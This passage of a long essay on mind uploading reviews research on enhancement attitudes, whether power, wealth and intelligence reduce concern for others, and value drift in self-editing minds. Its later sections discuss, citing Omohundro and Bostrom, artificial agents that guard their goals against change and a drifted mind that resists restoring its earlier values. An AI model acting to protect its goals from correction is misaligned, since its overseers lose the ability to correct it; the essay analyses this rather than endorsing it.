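The same research group had looked at other influences in four studies, published in 2018, with 952 participants in total. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who valued moral purity, tended to condemn the scientist. Science fiction fans, younger people and people who were anxious about death tended to approve.

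People who condemned suicide also tended to approve of the upload, which the researchers had not expected. This suggests that many readers did not think the scientist had killed himself, although his body lay dead on the floor. They may have been influenced by the story's statement that he woke up. Laakasuo and colleagues later suggested that believers in an afterlife might disapprove of uploading because it looks like suicide to them, but the 2018 result counts against that explanation.

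The link with science fiction may mean that people become more accepting of uploading as they get used to the idea, or that people who already like the idea seek out stories about it. The age pattern is also ambiguous. Waite and Spencer found that younger Britons were keener on living forever, but they point out that people may lose their enthusiasm as they get older, in which case replacing one generation with the next would not change overall support. In Pew's survey, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want a brain chip after adjusting for other differences such as religion and education.

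Laakasuo's group later also found that people with a Machiavellian personality, who are more willing to manipulate others, tended to approve more of uploading. The study measured only approval. If manipulative people were also more likely to choose uploading, that would support Hibbard's fear about who gets such power.

### The traits people would rather leave alone

People are least willing to change the traits Hibbard most wanted to change. In four studies reported in 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve particular traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as kindness or feeling at ease with others, than traits such as memory or alertness.

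This makes sense if people want to still be themselves when they benefit from an enhancement. A student who takes a pill to remember more French expects to be the same person with a larger vocabulary. If he took a pill that made him far kinder, his friends might say he had become someone else, and he might agree. People may also be reluctant to become kinder because most think they are kind enough already.

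Hibbard's bargain would therefore require people to accept the enhancement they want least in order to get the ones he expected them to want most. Some people would accept those terms, but others would have one more reason to look for a clinic that doesn't enforce them.

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin also found that when an advertisement said a drug would *enable* people's true selves, rather than enhance them, people became as interested in changing fundamental traits as in changing others. A company selling Hibbard's upgrade could promise to make customers the loving people they had always meant to be. But if a slogan can change people's answers, probably neither answer reflects a settled view of who they are. It is therefore doubtful that a customer who accepted because of the slogan really agreed to the change.

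In a German experiment, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,142 people one of twelve descriptions of a futuristic wearable brain-computer interface (*The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*). The device helped with sight, hand control or concentration, and it either restored the ability, maintained it, improved it or took it beyond normal human limits. People were less willing to use a device for concentration than one for sight or hand control, and more willing to use one that restored a lost ability than one with any of the other three purposes.

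People also judged the concentration device less fair and less morally right, and these judgements statistically accounted for the whole difference in willingness. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the type of device affected people's answers. But they could not do the same with moral judgements, and someone who dislikes a device for another reason may call it unfair afterwards. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin had found that moral acceptability predicted whether people thought a drug should be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. It isn't clear why the German results differ, though a device that reads the brain may raise moral worries that a pill doesn't.

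The average willingness across all twelve descriptions was 4.6 out of 7, slightly above the middle. The devices described needed no surgery, and some restored lost abilities, so most people might still refuse an implant.

### Saying yes and signing up

Cryonics is one of the few speculative technologies for which we can compare what people say with what they do. In Waite and Spencer's survey, 13% of UK adults, equivalent to about seven million people, agreed that they would like to be frozen after death and revived centuries later. Cryonics organisations have only a few thousand members worldwide. Even if all of them lived in Britain, they would make up less than 0.1% of those seven million.

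Cost explains some of this gap. Preservation can cost as much as a car or a small flat, although many members pay through life insurance. Signing up also involves paperwork, awkward conversations with relatives and thinking about one's own death. But the wording of the survey question probably matters most. Respondents considered being frozen "so I can be revived", while real customers get only the freezing. Nobody has ever been revived, so someone who would love to wake up in 2400 can still refuse to pay for the procedure.

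The first clinics to offer uploading would face the same doubts, so polls in which uploading is guaranteed to work will probably overstate early demand. Demand may rise once people can talk to uploads. People who have been frozen can't tell their friends whether cryonics worked, but an upload could phone its old friends the next day and say that the procedure had gone well. Many people would find that call convincing, even though, as Agar's wager shows, it would be poor evidence that the original person had survived.

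People can also underestimate what they would accept. Arbaugh had never heard of Neuralink before his friend phoned, and his answers to a poll about brain chips before his accident would have revealed little about what he would do after it. Waite and Spencer note that people deeply mistrusted vaccination when it was new. But other technologies never gain acceptance, and a poll taken before anyone has used a product can't show whether it will.

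Polls are much more useful for finding out what people want from a technology, and what puts them off, than for predicting how many will eventually use it. The number of people willing to upload may also matter less than it seems, because a small group could be copied many times.

### Pressure from people who accept

In Pew's survey, 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if the chips became widespread, three times the share who wanted one. If the 60% are right, polls of what people want today could badly underestimate how many will accept a chip.

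Suppose a firm has 100 employees. Twenty want a chip for its own sake, another 20 would get one if at least 20% of their colleagues had one, 30 more would get one if at least 40% did, and the remaining 30 would always refuse. The first 20 get chips, which persuades the next 20, which persuades the next 30, so 70 employees end up with chips. If the second group had needed 25% of their colleagues to go first, only the first 20 employees would have gotten chips. In either case, a poll taken beforehand would find that 20% of employees wanted a chip.

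Hibbard could therefore be right that most people will upgrade, even if most of them do not want to. But his second step, that society will not forbid something most people want, would no longer apply. People who upgrade only to keep up might welcome a law that stopped everyone from upgrading.

For example, suppose two equally good lawyers are competing for a promotion worth 10 points to each of them. Getting a chip subtracts 2 points for its price, pain and risk, but guarantees the promotion if the other lawyer doesn't have one. If both or neither have a chip, each has an even chance. The table shows one lawyer's average result.

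| | Her rival has no chip | Her rival has a chip |
|---|---|---|
| She has no chip | 5 | 0 |
| She has a chip | 8 | 3 |

She is 3 points better off with a chip, whatever her rival does. Her rival is in the same position, so both get one and each ends up with 3 points instead of 5. Nobody forced either of them, but both would have been better off if the firm had banned chips.

The result changes if a chip is also good in itself. If it improved each lawyer's life by 4 points, whatever the other did, both would end up with 7, and a ban would harm them. People in Pew's survey expected some of both effects. Most thought chips would make workers more productive, but 57% thought they would widen the gap between rich and poor. The case for restricting chips would depend a great deal on how much of their value comes from beating other people.

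Pew notes that some US states have banned employers from requiring implants. These laws do not stop a firm from promoting whoever does the best work, which could still pressure workers to get implants. An off switch would also offer limited protection, because a worker who often turned off her chip might lose her job.

A choice can be free even when other people's choices affect it. People learn to drive because shops and jobs have moved to places they can't walk to, and few would say that anyone forced them. It matters whether someone who refuses can still have a decent life. A lawyer who misses a promotion because she refused a chip still had a choice, but she would have little choice if nobody without a chip could find work.

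Much of the pressure to upload might come from families. Thornton's participants most wanted to be there for their loved ones, and their loved ones may want that too. A dying father might agree to upload because his daughter begs him to, just as he might agree to another round of chemotherapy for her sake. But if chemotherapy works, he recovers, whereas an upload could be a perfect copy that is not him. His daughter would still have someone who remembers her childhood, and she might never know the difference. Her confidence that the upload is her father should not reassure him, because he alone bears the risk that he will not survive.

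## Whether power and intelligence make people care less

Nobody has ever met an upgraded mind, so the nearest evidence about whether one would keep caring for other humans comes from people who have more power, money or intelligence than those around them. Nearly everyone cares about somebody, even though Hibbard thought humans were selfish to begin with, and researchers have tested whether having an advantage weakens that concern. The advantages in their studies are tiny compared with an upgraded mind's, since even a millionaire depends on other people for food and medical care.

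### Feeling powerful

In *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008), Gerben van Kleef and colleagues studied how people respond to a stranger's pain. They asked 118 undergraduates how much power they had in their relationships, using statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". The students then took turns, in pairs, describing something that had caused them great suffering.

Listeners who felt they had little power reported more distress and compassion the more upset the speaker was. Powerful listeners' feelings did not rise with the speaker's distress, even though speakers told them slightly more intense stories. Heart recordings suggested that powerful listeners were calming themselves as the speaker grew more upset.

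The powerful listeners were about as good as the others at judging how upset the speaker was. But they were less interested in making friends with the speaker, which van Kleef and colleagues think is the most plausible explanation for the difference. If that is right, an upgraded mind might understand ordinary humans well and still feel little for them, because it would need their friendship even less.

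However, the students already felt powerful or powerless when they arrived, so something else about them may explain the result. For example, a student with plenty of friends might feel powerful and have little need for another. The effect on distress was also barely statistically significant.

Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi avoided the first problem in *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014) by assigning people to groups at random. KMUW's *A Sense of Power Can Do a Number on Your Brain* (2013) describes the procedure. One group wrote about a time when they had depended on others for help, and another about a time when they had been in charge. Everyone then watched a video of a hand squeezing a ball. Watching an action normally makes the brain areas used to perform it more excitable. The researchers measured this effect, called motor resonance, with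 magnetic pulses to the brain. It was weaker in people who had written about being in charge.

Motor resonance, the brain's mirroring of a movement someone sees, is very different from compassion. *Empathic Dimensions Influence Motor Resonance Magnitude* (Guidali, Franca and colleagues, 2025) found a link between empathy and motor resonance when people watched actions directed at an object, but not when they watched other movements. Squeezing a ball is an action directed at an object, so motor resonance measured while people watch it may have something to do with empathy. But a person whose brain barely mirrors a stranger's hand movements might still help that stranger when they are hurt.

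Other researchers have struggled to repeat related results. In a 2006 experiment, people who had recalled having power were more likely to draw an E on their forehead so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the Many Labs 3 project found no evidence that power affects how people take others' perspectives. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk's *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (2017) reports an estimate too imprecise to show whether power made people better or worse at it. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* lists a 2025 replication of a study of empathic concern as a failure. The 136 people in the replication's powerful condition did not differ significantly from the 129 in its powerless one.

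Newer evidence also supports the other side. Luo and Schnall's 2023 conference poster, *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, reports that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review, concludes that power decreases empathy and compassion, but it relies partly on the two studies by van Kleef's and Hogeveen's teams.

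*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pools far more data, from 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. The results support the theory that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint. A person could change in all these ways without caring less about others. If power mainly removes restraint, the effect of an upgrade would depend a great deal on who got it. A generous person might give more away, while a vindictive one might take revenge.

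Feeling powerful may dull sympathy a little, but the evidence is weak. It also comes mostly from people who felt powerful for an hour in a laboratory, and centuries of real power might affect a mind quite differently.

### Being rich

In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues reported experiments in which people of higher class were more likely to break the law while driving, take valuable goods from others and lie in negotiations, according to *In Japan, individuals of higher social class engage in other-oriented humor*.

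*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) describes the usual explanation for such results. Poorer people have less money and face more threats, so they have to rely on others and pay more attention to them. By this reasoning, an upgraded mind that hardly relied on ordinary humans would treat them worse than millionaires do.

But Korndörfer and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Across eight studies with large samples from several countries, higher-class people tended to be more helpful and generous. Surveys may overstate how caring rich people are, though, because the rich can more easily afford to give and may feel more pressure to look generous.

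*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. Someone in a mail company uniform delivered letters meant for someone else to 180 wealthy and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. On average, the wealthy households had about 90 times as much wealth as the poor ones. Through the envelope, people could see a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a bank transfer card that only the grandson could use.

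| Contents of the letter | Wealthy households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Cash | 77% | 28% |

The card gives the fairer comparison because no one could gain money by keeping it. Financial pressure explained part of the gap. Poor households became less likely to return a letter with each week after payday. Adjusting for this and for the distances to the mailbox and the grandson's home reduced the gap for cards from 38 percentage points to 31.

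The researchers also offered other households €20 to post a letter. Sixty percent of the poor households and 69% of the wealthy ones posted it. Wealthy households were less likely to post a letter for €20 than to return a stranger's letter for no reward.

Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, repeated 22 studies with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. One was Piff's negotiation task, which originally had 108 participants. In that task, higher-class people were slightly *less* willing to deceive in the United States, France and India, with no clear difference in Switzerland. Higher-class people reported slightly less compassion in the United States, but the correlation was only about 0.03, and there was no clear difference in the other three countries.

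Some other results are less reassuring. Higher-class people scored higher on narcissism in three of the four countries, and on entitlement in three. Participants in every country rated highly educated people above less educated ones, and higher-class participants did so more strongly. An upgraded mind might similarly look down on people who could not follow its conversation, even if it was always honest with them.

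*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 471 studies with a total of 2.34 million participants, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). Overall, higher-class people were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*.

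Money does not seem to make people care less, which is a mildly good sign for upgraded minds. But rich people live under the same laws as everyone else, and they need employees, customers and neighbours. The experiment shows that very rich people will do a stranger a small favour, but they gave up almost nothing to do it. People told Andreoni's team that reposting a letter would take about three minutes.

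Money may not be what makes wealthier people more helpful. In *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, a study of lost letters across urban suburbs, return rates varied with residents' education and occupations but not consistently with their economic resources. If education makes people more helpful, greater intelligence might too.

### Cooperation among more intelligent people

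The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again.

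The researchers gave university students a pattern-reasoning test and then put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups, without telling them why. At first, both groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the high scorers cooperated in 80% to 90% of rounds and the low scorers in about 40%.

The high scorers might have cooperated because they cared more about their partners, or because they saw that cheating would leave them worse off later. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. When Proto and colleagues asked people whether they cooperated because it felt right or made them feel nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers. In most sessions, the gap in cooperation also disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%. If the high scorers had been kinder, they should have kept cooperating more than the low scorers even then.

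The low scorers' mistakes fit this explanation too. They were more likely than the high scorers to cheat right after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost them far more when their partner retaliated. In another game, where cheating brought no immediate gain, both groups learned to cooperate and kept doing so. The high scorers were also at least as quick as the low scorers to punish a partner who cheated.

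Students who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, cooperated more at first, but the difference faded. It seems that concern for others can get cooperation started, but foresight does more to keep it going.

When high and low scorers played together without knowing each other's scores, the high scorers did not end up exploiting the low scorers. Both groups' earnings rose and converged by the end. This is encouraging, but the low scorers could still punish anyone who cheated them.

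### When one side cannot punish

A simpler example shows why punishment matters so much. Two players each get 3 points a round when both cooperate. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 points that round, and the partner gets 0. The partner then never cooperates again, so both get 1 point in every later round.

Whether a player gains by cheating depends on the weight, *w*, that she gives the next round relative to this one. She might give it a low weight because she is impatient or because the relationship may soon end. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 now plus 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

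If the partner cannot punish, or even stop cooperating, the cheat gets 5 every round.

| Weight on the next round | Cooperate for ever | Cheat and get punished | Cheat a partner who cannot punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |

Someone who cheats a helpless partner always gains more than someone who cooperates, and the difference grows the more the cheater values the future. A very patient and far-sighted mind would therefore have no selfish reason to treat such a partner well.

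The condition shows when cooperation *can* last, not whether people will sustain it. In Proto's game, the required weight was just (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08, but cooperation was usually low even when the chance of another round was 50%. Someone who cooperates first risks getting 12 points while her partner gets 50, which discourages people from trying.

Weak punishment may not be enough to keep an upgraded mind cooperating. If ordinary humans could only reduce its payoff to 2 points a round, it would need to give the next round a weight of at least 0.67. If they could not reduce its payoff below the 3 points it got from cooperating, no weight would be enough.

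Upgraded minds could punish one another for cheating ordinary humans. They might do it because they cared about humans, but they could also have a selfish reason. Any upgraded mind may one day fall behind a newer one, so each would benefit from a general rule against exploiting weaker minds. It is hard to predict whether they would enforce the rule for humans or only for each other.

Without enforcement, ordinary humans would have to rely on the upgraded mind's concern for them. If the mind values each point a human gets at a fraction *c* of its own, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*c* a round, while cheating is worth 5 because the human gets nothing. The mind cooperates only if *c* is at least two-thirds, so one that valued a human's points half as much as its own would still cheat her every round, even though it cared about her quite a lot.

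*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on how people behave towards a less intelligent partner. A hundred people played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Some could see their own score on a reasoning test and roughly how their partner had scored.

When players knew that their partner had scored lower, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round, and the effect was larger when the gap in scores was wider. As a result, the lower scorers lost about two points in that round. Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers did not trust their partners to understand the game, which is different from not caring about them.

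In a second game, players did best by choosing the same option, but each preferred a different one. The player who got her preferred option earned 48 points, and the other earned 25. Players who knew that their partner had scored lower pushed harder for their own preference, but not when the smaller payoff was only 12. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that these players expected more resistance because their partners had more to lose by giving in. The experiment cannot rule out that they also felt sorry for anyone left with 12 points.

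These students' scores differed by a few questions on a test, and the lower scorers could still retaliate. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the hope that the cooperation in Proto's groups would extend to less intelligent partners. The foresight that keeps clever people honest with their equals could lead an upgraded mind to conclude that it would gain nothing by being honest with humans.

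### How people treat less intelligent animals

Humans already have almost complete power over many less intelligent animals that cannot punish them. Although many people like animals, humans kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, often after keeping them in conditions that most people would find distressing to watch.

The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues examined the reasons in *Humans First* (2022), a set of six studies with 2,217 participants. They asked people to choose between helping humans and helping animals, and varied the mental capacities of each. Participants gave more weight to individuals with greater capacities. But most still put humans first when the animals had equal or greater capacities, which suggests that people favour humans partly for their mental capacities and partly because they are human.

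Both tendencies could survive an upgrade, and they might conflict. If an upgraded mind still thought of itself as human, loyalty to its own kind could protect people far less intelligent than itself. If it came to see itself as something else, ordinary humans would be both less capable and outsiders, roughly as pigs are to us today. Many of Caviola's participants thought that every species should put its own members first, so they might have to accept an upgraded species favoring itself over humans.

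The comparison with animals is too gloomy in one respect, because people have no family ties to chickens. An upgraded mind would probably remember its human parents and might still have friends who had not upgraded. Ordinary humans could also explain what they wanted and object when they did not get it. People often give devoted care to babies and to relatives with advanced dementia, so a large gap in intelligence does not by itself destroy concern. But that care goes mostly to particular people, and an upgraded mind could be kind to its old friends while neglecting everyone else.

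### Singer's expanding circle

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer is more hopeful about what intelligence does to concern. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argued that evolution gave humans some concern for their relatives and their group, and that reasoning then extends it:

1. People who live together have to justify their behaviour to each other.
2. "It is good for me" does not persuade anyone else, so they need reasons that others in the group could accept.
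3. Anyone who reasons this way has to admit that their own interests count no more than the similar interests of others in the group.
4. The same reasoning applies to outsiders, because the group's interests are no more special than one person's were.

Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. He thought reasoning should eventually lead people to care about every creature that can suffer, including animals. An upgraded mind would presumably reason better than any human, so it might come closer to caring that widely.

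The argument is weakest at its first step, because people justify themselves to those whose agreement they need, and upgraded minds might need only each other's. A mind could also stop partway through the argument without contradicting itself, by holding that more capable minds count for more. A mind that benefited from this view would have a motive to believe it, whether or not it is justified.

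An older objection comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot make anyone want anything. A perfectly logical mind that cared about nobody could follow all four steps and remain unmoved. This objection matters less for people who upgrade, since nearly all of them would start with some concern for others, which Singer's argument could build on.

There is some direct evidence that moral argument changes what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article and discussed it in class for 50 minutes. The share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

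That is a real effect from a single class, and a mind with centuries to think might change much more. But the students could easily buy something else for lunch, and most of them probably kept eating meat. Humanity's treatment of animals is a larger test of Singer's view. Billions of people can follow his reasoning, and some have changed their diets because of it, yet farming still kills animals on an enormous scale. When concern conflicts with something people want every day, reasoning usually doesn't seem to change what they do.

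Singer's argument is therefore most hopeful when kindness requires little sacrifice. The wealthy Dutch households gave up very little by returning a letter, and most of them did. A very rich upgraded mind might likewise keep every ordinary human fed, housed and healthy at a cost it would barely notice. But if humans occupied land or used energy that it badly wanted, it would have to care about them more than most people have so far cared about animals to keep providing for them.

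## How editing, copying and competition could change what upgraded minds value

Even if the first upgraded minds kept every ordinary human fed, housed and healthy, their concern for humans might not last. A mind in a computer could edit itself, copy itself, and compete with other minds for money and computing power. Any of these could reduce overall concern for humans, even if nobody intended it. One way this could happen is value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about that the mind did not plan or would not have approved beforehand.

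### Why a mind might guard its goals

A mind that can rewrite itself has a reason to be careful about what it changes. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an artificial agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. It would then spend its future destroying what it used to love, so an agent that can foresee this will refuse the change.

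Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, if it still has those goals later, so it has a reason to protect them now. A mother will readily change her mind about which doctor is best for her son, because the doctor is only a means to his health. But she would be horrified by a pill that made her stop caring about his health. If upgraded minds are like her, those that are kind will try to stay that way.

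Both writers allow exceptions, some of which are bad for ordinary humans. Bostrom notes that an agent might delete part of a goal if it takes up a lot of memory and rarely affects a decision. An upgraded mind that had not dealt with an ordinary human for a thousand years might delete its concern for them for this reason. Omohundro describes an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and shows it to its enemies to deter them from attacking. A kind mind could do this purely to protect its friends, but it would then really want revenge.

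The argument also depends on exactly what the mind wants. Omohundro imagines a chess machine whose goal is to increase its own recorded count of games won. It could stop playing chess and change the count. People have a milder version of this problem, because someone who wants her friends to be well also wants to stop worrying about them. At present, to stop worrying, she usually has to help them or at least find out that they are fine. An upgraded mind could turn the worry down without doing either.

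### Why people might let their values change

The case for protecting goals from change is strongest for a mind that can look up what its goals are, which people can't do. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson says an emulated person would inherit desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". Someone who doesn't know exactly what she values can't easily check whether an edit has changed her values.

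People also happily accept some changes to their values. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child once it arrives. She may want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent and accept the new love as part of it. Either way, she has agreed in advance to a large change in her final goals, and few people would call that a mistake.

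Parenthood usually adds to what a person cares about, but the same openness to change could also let concern shrink. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagines a person who is having a bad day and alters her brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss had seemed unappealing to her, but it seems less strange after the change, so she goes a little further. She approves of each step as she takes it, though she would have refused the combined result at the start.

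Some changes would happen without anyone choosing them. Bostrom warns that uploading, or a later enhancement, could corrupt the motives a mind inherited from its human original. This seems especially likely if engineers make minds cleverer by trying alterations and keeping whichever ones raise scores on reasoning tests, because those tests would not measure whether a mind had also become less caring.

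### Losing one per cent at a time

If each edit leaves a mind with 99% of its remaining concern for ordinary humans, then after *n* edits it has 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of its original concern.

| Edits | Concern left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 41 | 66% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

A mind that made one such edit a week would be down to 5% of its original concern in under six years. Its behavior could change much earlier, because concern may only make a difference above some level. In the cheating game from the discussion of power, a mind that began by valuing a helpless human's points as highly as its own would start to cheat her after the 41st edit.

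The model assumes that every edit reduces concern for others. If each edit were equally likely to raise concern by 1% or lower it by 1%, then after 300 edits it would still be within a fifth of its starting level about three times in four. The 5% figure therefore applies to a mind under some steady pressure to care less. Such pressure could plausibly arise because concern for others can be painful and use up resources, but nobody knows how strong it would be.

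It also leaves out deliberate repair. A mind could save a copy of itself before the first edit and compare itself with that copy after each later one. If it restored a tenth of the missing concern each time, its concern would settle at about 92% of its original level. Even restoring a hundredth each time would hold it at about 50%.

In principle, a mind could easily restore its earlier values from a saved copy, but it would have to want to. A mind whose concern has fallen to 60% has new final goals, and Omohundro's argument, which was supposed to show that such drift would be prevented, implies that it now has a reason to protect them. It may look back at the saved copy as adults look back at the intense loyalties they had at twelve.

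A cautious person would therefore arrange the repairs before making any edits. She could make them automatic, or let a few trusted friends restore her saved values if they all agreed that she had changed for the worse. The arrangement would have to be hard to undo, because a much more intelligent version of her might later want to undo it.

### What brain stimulation does to patients

The 1% figure is invented, and there is little evidence about how much altering one part of a person's brain changes what they care about. The nearest human case is probably deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and a device in the chest that sends them electrical pulses. Doctors use it mostly to treat movement problems in Parkinson's disease.

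Some patients or their families have reported unintended changes. In 2006 the neurologist Michael Schüpbach and his colleagues described Parkinson's patients who could move much better after the operation but had trouble with their marriages or their work, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. In a Dutch case that philosophers often cite, stimulation let a severely disabled man move again but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that restored his movement without causing mania. While the device was off and his judgement was intact, he chose to have it turned on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

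Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. In 2018 the ethicist Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the widespread belief that stimulation changes personality. Much of the literature relied on single cases. Doctors also usually reduce a patient's Parkinson's drugs after the operation, and this reduction can cause apathy. The disease itself affects mood too. If a husband seems distant a year later, the cause may be the stimulation, the drug reduction or the disease.

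Deep brain stimulation therefore gives only weak support to the idea that edits have moral side effects. The Dutch case shows that a device meant to fix movement can alter mood and judgement, but there is no good evidence that patients steadily lose concern for other people. The electrodes also stimulate a whole region at once, so a more precise edit might have fewer side effects. However, an edit meant to raise intelligence enormously would presumably affect far more of the brain.

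### Whether people would protect their kindness

People seem to see their moral traits as more central to who they are than any other part of their minds. In 2014 the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols reported five experiments testing which mental changes people think would make someone a different person. Participants judged that changes in moral character mattered most, followed by memories of one's own life and then basic abilities such as perception.

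Strohminger and Nichols followed this in 2015 with a study of real changes, questioning relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, ALS, or frontotemporal dementia. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and honesty while leaving memory fairly intact, and relatives of these patients were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else. Once the researchers took moral changes into account, memory loss had no measurable effect on this feeling.

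This fits Riis, Simmons and Goodwin's finding that people were reluctant to take a pill for kindness, and it adds to the difficulty with Hibbard's hard-wired love. A woman might accept that she would still be herself with a thousand times more memory, but think that a version of her engineered to love all humanity was a stranger.

The direction of the change seems to matter, though. In 2015 the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people a story about a man whose character changes after a brain injury. They were more inclined to think he was still the same man if he had gone from cruel to kind than from kind to cruel. So engineered kindness may feel less like death than engineered cruelty would. Many people apparently believe that there is a good person underneath, and would see the new kindness as that person coming out. But a man who is proud of his toughness may see it differently if he is the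 one being changed.

These studies measure what people think about identity, so they cannot establish who actually survives, and most people have never considered uploading. But people's beliefs will affect what they agree to, and the findings are mildly encouraging about value drift. Someone who believes her conscience makes her who she is will guard it more carefully than her memory for faces. She has the kind of reason to protect her values that Omohundro expects machines to have, even though she could not write those values down.

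The protection is weakest against small changes. Strohminger and Nichols asked about large losses, and a 1% loss might not feel like a change of identity. People with frontotemporal dementia are often unaware of how much they have changed, while their families notice and are distressed. Ordinary humans who knew an upgraded mind before its first edit might be the best judges of how it had changed, though it would still have to be willing to listen to them.

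### Copies of the few who say yes

Even if every mind guarded its own values perfectly, the values of the whole population could change, because some minds would have far more copies than others. Hanson set out how this might happen in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using an uploaded contract lawyer as his example:

1. She is willing to be copied as long as the copy would find its life worth living.
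2. A lender pays for the copy's computer, and the copy repays the loan from its wages.
3. The arrangement still pays when there are ten copies, or ten thousand, so the copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest she will accept.
4. Lawyers who want more than that lose their work, whether or not they have uploaded.

If one uploaded lawyer were willing to copy herself many times and work for very low pay, a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of her. Most other uploaded people might refuse to work for so little, but that would not stop her.

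Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies this to a whole economy. He calls an emulated person an "em" and all the copies of one original a "clan". He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. With about eight billion people alive, the originals of those clans would be one person in eight million. If 99.99% of humanity refused to upload, 800,000 volunteers would remain, 800 times the number needed for 1,000 clans. Blackford and Broderick's collection argues that people who believe they will survive uploading will buy it as soon as it works, whatever philosophers decide.

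The population of uploads could also grow quickly, because each copy starts out fully trained. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber living humans in under three years.

Hanson expects lenders to favour copies of capable people who find life worth living even when it is hard. The copies would also have to be relaxed about being deleted. An employer might copy a rested worker each morning and delete the copy in the evening, and Hanson thinks the successful clans would see this much as people see forgetting a party because they were drunk. Someone who saw it as death would refuse such jobs and so have fewer copies.

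None of these traits is unkind, and Hanson thinks productive people also tend to be agreeable and conscientious. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" humans instead. His question seems a good one. Employers would select for kindness towards colleagues and customers because it helps the work, but they would have little reason to select for kindness towards ordinary humans, who would not be their colleagues or customers.

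Perhaps someone could choose the first uploads for their values. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose in *Uploading Brain into Computer* looking for a volunteer who dislikes conflict and cares about everyone's welfare, and getting to know candidates during a long training period like the one NASA gave its early astronauts. This would help at the start, but as they acknowledge, the upload's experiences would keep shaping it, and nobody could make later lenders use the same criteria.

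Hanson's forecast assumes that brain emulation would arrive while AI was still less than halfway to human ability, so employers would badly need emulated workers. That assumption now looks doubtful because AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. If machines already do most jobs when the first person uploads, employers will have much less reason to copy her. She might still copy herself because she likes company or wants political influence, in which case the people who most wanted copies would have the most. Hanson was never very confident about the details. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes his estimate that, even if his main assumptions hold, his analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations.

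### Whether the copies would leave humans their property

Ordinary humans could not earn a living in Hanson's world, but he thinks they could live very well on investments. The economy might double every few weeks, so a modest shareholding would soon be worth a fortune. He compares humans to today's retired people, "who we rarely kill or steal from".

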